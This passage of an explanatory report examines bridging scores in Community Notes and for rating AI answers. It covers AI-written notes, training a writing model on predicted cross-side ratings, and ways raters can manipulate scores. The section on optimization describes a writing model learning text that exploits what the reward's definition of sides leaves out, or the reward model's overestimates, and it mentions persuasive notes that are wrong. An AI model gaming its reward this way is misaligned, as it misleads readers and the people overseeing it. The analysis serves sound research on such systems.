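In a follow-up test of the jury's contribution, 20 participants preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time. Selection therefore helped, but much of the advantage over existing notes probably came from having an AI combine them.

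### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Supernotes uses predicted ratings to choose among drafts and leaves the writing model unchanged. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using predicted ratings to train the writing model, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. The usual way to train a model on human feedback is to have a small group of people compare pairs of answers, then reward the model for answers they would prefer. The proposal replaces that reward with a predicted bridging score.

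First, a reward model predicts how various types of rater would rate a draft. The factorization then turns the predictions into an item intercept, and training makes drafts with high intercepts more likely. Li and colleagues describe these steps in words. With the raters' positions held fixed, as in Supernotes, the reward R for a draft y could be

$$(i_y,f_y)=\arg\min_{i,f}\sum_{u\in J}\big(\hat r_u(y)-\mu-i_u-i-f f_u\big)^2+\lambda_i i^2+\lambda_f f^2,\qquad R(y)=i_y,$$

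where J is the simulated jury and r̂ᵤ(y) is rater u's predicted rating. The other symbols have the same meaning as in the Community Notes model.

This reward discourages divisive drafts less than it seems to. Both sides always vote in a simulated jury, as they do in a paid panel that rates everything, so the unequal penalties have almost no effect. With jurors at +1 and −1 and no differences in leniency, the intercept is roughly the midpoint between the two sides' approval. A draft with predicted approval of 1.00 from one side and 0.50 from the other gets a reward of 0.75, while a draft with 0.70 from both gets 0.70, so training would favour the more divisive draft. Subtracting the size of the draft's factor from the reward would reverse the order in this example, giving 0.50 and 0.70.

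Li and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding drafts that try something new, and they want only humans to rate the notes that compete for display.

X has since built part of this. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer uses two models, one of which, CN Grok, had extra training on what people previously found helpful. The program takes up to three drafts from each model and filters them with several checks. In one check, another specially trained Grok model predicts whether a note will reach "helpful" status. This is simpler than the 2025 proposal, which advises against predicting the final status directly and would instead predict how each type of rater responds.

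The program also uses inferred sides after it submits a note. X reports counts of the early ratings separately for raters with negative, neutral and positive factors. A statistical model predicts the note's outcome from these counts, and the program deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

Miller and colleagues don't give the formula for CN Grok's reward, so nobody outside X can tell whether it includes predicted ratings from opposed sides. They also leave comparisons between writing techniques to future work, so the Community Writer's results show that a system with such training can succeed, but not how much the training contributed. Training on an intercept calculated from simulated raters remains a proposal. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which trains a model on citations. Citations measure popularity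 among researchers and involve no opposed sides.

### What optimization adds to the problem of sides

Ranking existing notes by a score only selects from what people have written, but a model that writes to maximize the score can produce text that nobody would otherwise have written, including text that exploits whatever the definition of sides leaves out.

Suppose the score compares Democrats with Republicans, and half of each party trusts institutions. One draft has 70% approval in every group. Another has 100% approval among people who trust institutions and 50% among those who don't. The second draft gets the higher reward because it has 75% approval in both parties. Its factor on the party axis is zero, so a reward that subtracts the factor would also favour it. The reward penalizes the division over trust only to the extent that it lowers average approval.

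Some overlap between the two divisions would help. If only 30% of Republicans trusted institutions, 65% of Republicans would approve of the second draft, and a reward based on the lower of the two parties' approval rates would favour the first draft.

A simulated jury can make the problem worse. In Supernotes, two jurors with the same intercept and factor have the same predicted probabilities for every note, even if one trusts health agencies and the other doesn't. The jurors' predictions can't differ along a second axis. Adding jurors doesn't help unless the model has more information about each one.

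Prediction errors cause a separate problem, because the model has often overrated the draft it scores highest. Suppose the true scores of 100 drafts have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the prediction errors are independent and have the same standard deviation. The top draft's predicted score will be about 0.18 above the average draft's, but only half of that advantage will be real. In reinforcement learning the effect can be stronger, because the writer can learn to repeat phrases that the reward model overrates.

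The errors may also fall mainly on one side. If the typical error is 0.10 for Republicans and 0.05 for Democrats, about 80% of the overestimate in the winner's approval will be in its Republican approval. Training would then produce text fitted to the model's mistaken predictions about Republicans, and the predicted scores would still look balanced.

The jury may have overestimated intercepts in the Supernotes test. De and colleagues used only posts for which the jury gave the Supernote an intercept above 0.40, but the participants' ratings gave an average of 0.32. Selecting for high jury intercepts would produce a shortfall like this, but the cause might also be the difference between paid participants and volunteers on X, or the small number of ratings (about five per note).

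Over time, optimization could also weaken the evidence for the sides, because new raters who see mostly notes that please everyone will be hard to assign to a side. Li and colleagues caution that the current algorithm is calibrated on human-written notes. In June 2026, the Community Writer's notes received only 22% of ratings, so divisive human notes probably still supply most of the information about raters' positions.

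The arguments about a second axis and about errors in simulated raters follow from how the scores work, but no experiment described here trained a model on one set of sides and then measured approval of its writing among another set. The human tests show that AI can write notes with higher intercepts than existing ones, and Li and Bakker's ratings show that such a gain can come mostly from one side. X's public data identifies AI writers, so a researcher could fit a model with two axes and check whether AI-written notes divide people more along the second axis than human notes on the same posts. X could isolate the effect of training by comparing CN Grok with the standard Grok model on the random 10% of posts where the Community Writer was allowed to submit a note from each.

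## Choosing a definition and reporting it

A builder choosing between definitions of the sides can compare how easily people can manipulate each one, how missing raters affect it, what it reveals about people, and how much it changes over time. People also disagree on ethical grounds about whose divisions should count, and measurement cannot settle that disagreement.

### Manipulation

A one-sided item looks bridging only if it gets approval from the other side, and when groups are defined by declared party, people can fake that approval by giving the wrong party. Suppose 30% of real Republicans approve of an answer, and a share m of the people listed as Republicans are impostors who all approve of it. Measured Republican approval is then 0.30 + 0.70m, which reaches 0.50 when m is about 29%.

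How hard that is depends on who decides what each rater sees. On an open platform, 58 impostors among 200 listed Republicans could all go to the same item. In the PARETO study, each participant rated only four of 1,600 responses, so an impostor would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of seeing any particular response. Paid participants are more likely to lie for money, such as by claiming to be conservative when a survey pays conservatives more. Using labels that the panel recorded earlier, as Stray and colleagues did for recruitment, reduces this risk. People can lie about an issue position just as easily, but each lie helps them on only one issue.

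When sides are inferred from ratings, an attacker needs a false rating history, though using new accounts may make one unnecessary. The factorization places raters with little history near zero, and Goyal, Arora and Goel point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that these raters' votes affect the item intercept most.

Suppose five raters at +1 find a note helpful and five at −1 don't. With the penalties from the original Birdwatch model and no differences in leniency, the note's intercept is 0.49. Five more helpful votes from raters at +1 don't change it. If those five additional raters are instead new and the model puts them at zero, the intercept rises to 0.66. Requiring a minimum number of ratings per person helps, but an attacker could meet it by rating ten bland notes, since those ratings show almost nothing about a rater's side.

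*Gaming Consensus*, a study based on X's historical data, found that coordinated users could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. It also found that rating a note "not helpful" can raise its score. For example, suppose eight raters at +0.5 find a note helpful and two at −0.5 don't. The model gives the note an intercept of 0.49 and a factor of 1.0. Three secret supporters of the note, with established positions at +1, then rate it "not helpful". The note now looks less popular at the far end of its own side, so the model treats it as less partisan. Its factor drops to 0.13 and its intercept rises to 0.55, even though its average rating has fallen from 0.80 to 0.62.

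The researchers have since added defences to X's algorithm. A lowest-approval score with fixed sides doesn't have this weakness, because a negative vote can never raise it.

Ordinary rating behaviour can cause errors too. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the Community Notes algorithm on simulated raters. The algorithm was highly accurate when everyone rated every note. When raters preferred to rate notes from their own side, the algorithm withheld more helpful notes and published more unhelpful ones. The size of these errors depends on the simulation's assumptions. As a simple precaution, a builder can assign items to raters instead of letting them choose.

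### Giving some raters more influence

To discourage bad ratings, X introduced a score called Rating Impact in September 2022. It rises when a person's ratings match a note's final status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this system gives people in the minority a reason to vote with the majority.

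In a week-by-week reconstruction of raters' positions, the share of raters on the smaller side of the axis fell from 41.6% before 1 October 2022 to 36.2% after it, and those who remained there were closer to zero on average. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and the match of rater and note factors fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

The timing fits the argument, but other things changed that autumn. In October, Twitter began showing notes to all its American users and Elon Musk bought the company. The study has no comparison group of raters unaffected by the rule. Established raters did move further towards the majority than newcomers did, which is some support for the explanation but far from proof.

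As a remedy, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are. The builder fits the model once and calculates σᵤ², the average squared difference between rater u's actual and predicted ratings. In a second fit, each of rater u's ratings gets a weight of 1/σᵤ². Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority therefore keeps their influence. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this weighting reduced the mean error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.73% and the median error by 27.99%. It is still unknown whether it would also stop people from conforming.

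Goyal, Arora and Goel raise a serious objection to weights of this kind. A partisan who always votes with one side is easier to predict than a thoughtful moderate. If the typical prediction error is 0.10 for the partisan and 0.35 for the moderate, the partisan gets 12 times the weight. The three researchers calculated similar weights from 2024 data and found that the weights rose sharply with a rater's distance from zero. A score meant to reward agreement across sides would then depend mostly on the raters least willing to agree with the other side.

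Their own remedy adds one number per rater to the Community Notes model:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u i_n + f_u f_n.$$

The new term ρᵤ measures how strongly a person's ratings respond to a note's general quality after accounting for their leniency and viewpoint. It averages 1, and raters with lower values have less influence on the intercept. When a test made 1,000 real raters vote at random, by side, or always "helpful", their average ρ fell to 0.48, while everyone else's stayed at 1.00.

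The researchers also simulated organised attacks, in which each of 100 groups of experienced raters gave the lowest rating to good notes from the opposite side. The table shows how far the attacks typically moved the notes' scores, in standard deviations. Each figure is the square root of the published average squared movement.

| Attackers per group | Standard model | With rater quality | Reduction |
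|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 22% |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 17% |

The published reductions, which range from 8.2% to 38.8%, are larger because they are calculated from the squared movements. By either measure, the attacks still worked, but less well.

Goyal, Arora and Goel also report that their model reaches the same accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. That reduction seems too large for such a mild change in weights. Four raters in five have weights between 0.79 and 1.21, and by the researchers' own formula, ignoring differences that small should require only about 3% more ratings. The fitted weights may understate the true differences, but part of the reduction could also come from the test, which compared each model with its own later estimates instead of an independent standard.

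The researchers acknowledge that attackers could also rate honestly for months to earn influence and then use it on a few notes. Another risk is that the model may lack an axis on which raters differ. For example, if raters differ in their trust in institutions but the model has only a left-right axis, people whose level of trust is less common may look insensitive to quality and lose influence. The model still improved predictions with two axes, but the researchers didn't report which raters lost influence.

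For a paid panel, assigning the items and checking labels against earlier answers is usually enough protection. An open platform needs more, including a minimum number of votes from raters with well-established positions on each side. Nudo and colleagues also suggest capping each person's activity or giving the most active raters less weight.

### Missing raters

A side inferred from ratings is less reliable when the rater has few ratings. In the large refit by Andreou and Sirivianos, about 44% of the 1.07 million raters had fewer than 50. When these raters are included, the two clusters on the main axis merge into a single peak around zero, so dividing all raters by the sign of their factor would assign many people to a side on little evidence.

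Many items also lack raters. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that 88.5% of Community Notes stayed in "needs more ratings", some because they never received five ratings. A builder who knows raters' parties can see that an item needs more Republicans and invite them. With inferred sides, the builder can invite people from the missing side only after they have rated enough other items to show which side they are on.

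Andreou and Sirivianos advise against relaxing the requirements for small language communities, where an organised group needs the fewest people to take over. They recommend recruiting more raters instead.

Declared answers can also help to place new raters on an inferred axis. The usual penalty on a rater's factor amounts to assuming that an unknown person is near zero. If raters have stated their party, the builder can replace the penalty λ_f fᵤ² with

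$$\lambda_f (f_u - m_g)^2,$$

where m_g is the average position of experienced raters in party g. A new Republican then starts at the Republican average and moves away from it as ratings arrive. A liar could use this to start on the other side, so new raters shouldn't count towards a side's minimum until they have rated some divisive items.

The builder must also decide how much influence new raters have. In the model with rater quality, new raters start with ρ at 1, which gives them normal influence until their ratings suggest otherwise. Goyal, Arora and Goel note that starting ρ at 0 would make raters earn their influence. That would resist manipulation better, but scores would take longer to settle.

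### Privacy

In the European Union, asking people which party they support means collecting sensitive data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the processing of personal data "revealing" political opinions unless an exception applies. The same rule covers positions on political issues, as well as ethnicity and religion. Age and gender are ordinary personal data. The most useful exception is explicit consent for a specified purpose. Another covers scientific research, but it needs a basis in EU or national law.

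The rule also covers inferred political opinions. In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that data can be sensitive even if they reveal a protected trait only indirectly. The case concerned published declarations that named people's partners and so could reveal their sexual orientation. In July 2023, the court added in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company meant to obtain it.

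Neither case was about rating factors, so applying them here takes some interpretation. A factor that separates supporters of different parties would probably count as revealing political opinions, even if it misplaces many people. A survey showing that the factor matches party affiliation would strengthen that conclusion. Replacing names with codes doesn't change this for a builder who can still link the codes to accounts. The European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in November 2025, so a builder should check the current text.

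Consent is simpler with declared sides, because a party question can come with its own request for consent, and people can skip it and still rate items. With inferred sides, the builder should tell people before they start that their ratings will place them on a scale that may reflect their politics. Someone who objects can't easily take part, because the builder infers their position from those same ratings.

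Publishing the data is also riskier with inferred sides. A builder who uses declared party can publish each party's approval without releasing anyone's answers. X publishes individual ratings under coded identities so that outsiders can check the inferred sides. Anyone can use these ratings to estimate each contributor's position, so if the link between codes and accounts leaked, it would also expose contributors' probable politics.

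### Change over time

Declared labels stay the same from year to year, while an inferred axis can move each time the builder refits the model to data that includes new raters, new topics or different voting habits.

The model that Alimohammadi and colleagues use to explain conformity shows how people can appear to change sides without changing their minds. If raters give some weight to the result they expect, a person's estimated position is roughly

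$$\hat f_u = w f_u + (1-w)c.$$

Here fᵤ is the person's true position, w is the weight they give to their own view, and c is the position one would infer from votes for the expected result. Suppose the majority is on the positive side, w is 0.8 and c is 0.5. Someone at −0.4 then appears at −0.22, and everyone between −0.125 and zero appears to belong to the majority.

The mix of raters can also change while people are rating a single item. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes and finds that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their "helpful" status. Displaying a note brought a surge of new ratings and changed the political leaning of its ratings. A score calculated before display therefore reflects a different group of raters from one calculated a week later, and a builder who compares the two should say when the ratings arrived.

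To track changes in the axis, a builder can keep a set of divisive items, include some of them in every new rater's assignment, and hold their factors fixed when refitting the model. This keeps the scale comparable across refits, though the old items may eventually lose their meaning. The builder should also archive the ratings behind each published score so that others can repeat the calculation after the live data change.

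### Whose divisions should count?

A bridging score lets each side block an item, so choosing the sides also determines who can do so. One view is that people should declare which group they belong to and be able to contest the list of groups. With inferred sides, a model assigns a rater a position that she didn't choose and may not recognise. European law lets people correct inaccurate personal data, but it's unclear what the correct position would be for a conservative whom the model has placed among liberals.

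The best reply is that people can choose only from the list a designer gave them. A designer who offers "Democrat" and "Republican" assumes that these are the people who need to agree. Inferring sides from ratings can reveal a conflict that nobody thought to ask about, as the second axis in Community Notes suggests. Declared labels can also give blocking power to groups that don't disagree about the items.

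Supporters of declared sides can answer that someone also designs inferred sides, by choosing the items, the penalties and the number of axes. Raters are much less likely to notice those choices than a missing box on a form. The "actual disagreement" in the data also comes mostly from the most active raters.

Either method can hide a minority's disagreement. Suppose 10% of raters belong to a religious minority, split evenly between left and right. An answer about religious dress is approved by 80% of everyone else but only 10% of the minority. On each side, 73% of raters approve, so the answer passes comfortably whether the builder uses declared party or an inferred left-right axis.

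Adding more axes may not solve the problem. A division between 10% and 90% of raters produces only 36% as much variation as an even division with the same gap in ratings (0.1 × 0.9 compared with 0.5 × 0.5). The minority's disagreement will therefore tend to appear on a later axis, if at all, even when it is just as strong. A fixed list of declared groups would capture it only if the designer had included religion.

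Goyal, Arora and Goel defend weighting raters by quality on the grounds that Community Notes gathers information and doesn't hold a vote. This is reasonable for a note about an election result, because some people are better than others at recognising a sound correction. It is much less convincing for approval of an AI answer about abortion, because someone who dislikes the answer for unusual reasons isn't necessarily a worse judge of it.

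Ovadya and Thorburn describe the aim of bridging as improving conflict rather than removing it. Someone therefore has to decide which conflict to improve, and that decision can't be derived from patterns in the ratings. If a group deserves to be heard however its members vote, as the organisers of the peacebuilding project believed of Palestinian citizens of Israel, the builder should ask people whether they belong to it. Inferred sides are more defensible when the aim is to keep partisan voting from determining which of thousands of notes people see. If a company wants to say that both Democrats and Republicans approve of its model's answers, it needs to ask raters for their party.

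### A procedure for choosing and reporting

The builder should first write down the conflict that the score is meant to bridge, such as "supporters and opponents of mass deportation" or "Democrats and Republicans". "People who disagree" is too vague, because any rating matrix contains many disagreements. The builder should also set the pass mark and list the possible definitions before calculating any scores, to avoid choosing whichever definition gives the most flattering result.

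The builder then asks a random sample of raters for their party and their positions on the issues the items discuss. Sampling limits the sensitive data collected, and a few hundred people are enough to show roughly how well the definitions match. Next, the builder fits models with different numbers of axes, keeps only the axes that improve predictions of held-out ratings, and compares the sampled raters' inferred positions with their answers. The table shows a made-up result for 300 raters and one axis.

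| Declared party | Negative end | Near zero | Positive end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat (120) | 84 | 24 | 12 |
| Republican (120) | 18 | 30 | 72 |
| Neither (60) | 18 | 27 | 15 |

Among partisans at either end, 84% are at the end expected for their party. But only 73% of the people at the positive end are Republicans, so calling their approval "Republican approval" would be misleading. The model also places more Republicans than Democrats near zero. The builder should make the same table for each issue position. If positions on deportation match the axis much better than party does, the axis probably reflects that issue more than general partisanship.

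Next, the builder scores every item under each definition and counts those whose status changes. Suppose that 90 of 500 answers pass under both party and inferred sides, 30 pass only by party, 20 pass only by inferred sides, and 360 fail under both. The 50 answers that change status are 10% of all answers, but 36% of the 140 that pass under at least one definition. The second percentage is more informative when most items fail under both definitions. Comparing random halves of the raters under a single definition shows how many changes to expect from chance. Items with too few raters on one side belong in a separate category, because counting them as failures would confuse missing votes with disagreement.

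The builder must then decide whether an item has to pass under every definition or just one. In this example, 90 answers pass under both definitions and 140 pass under at least one. Requiring all of them is safer when the score will train a model or support a public claim of neutrality, since text that passes only because of a gap in one definition may still fail under another. But each extra definition also makes a good item more likely to fail because of sampling error, so two or three are usually enough. Accepting items that pass under any one definition makes more sense for a first selection that people will review.

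The published result should include:

- the conflict, the exact survey questions, and how the builder treated people who gave no clear answer
- the number of raters on each side, both in total and for a typical item
- for inferred sides, the topics and dates of the ratings, the number of axes, the penalties and any filters
- the comparison of declared and inferred sides, with small groups combined so that nobody is identifiable
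- the number of items that pass under each definition, change status, or have too few ratings

In the example, 120 of the 500 answers passed with Democrats and Republicans as the sides, 110 passed with sides inferred from ratings, and 50 passed under only one of the two definitions.
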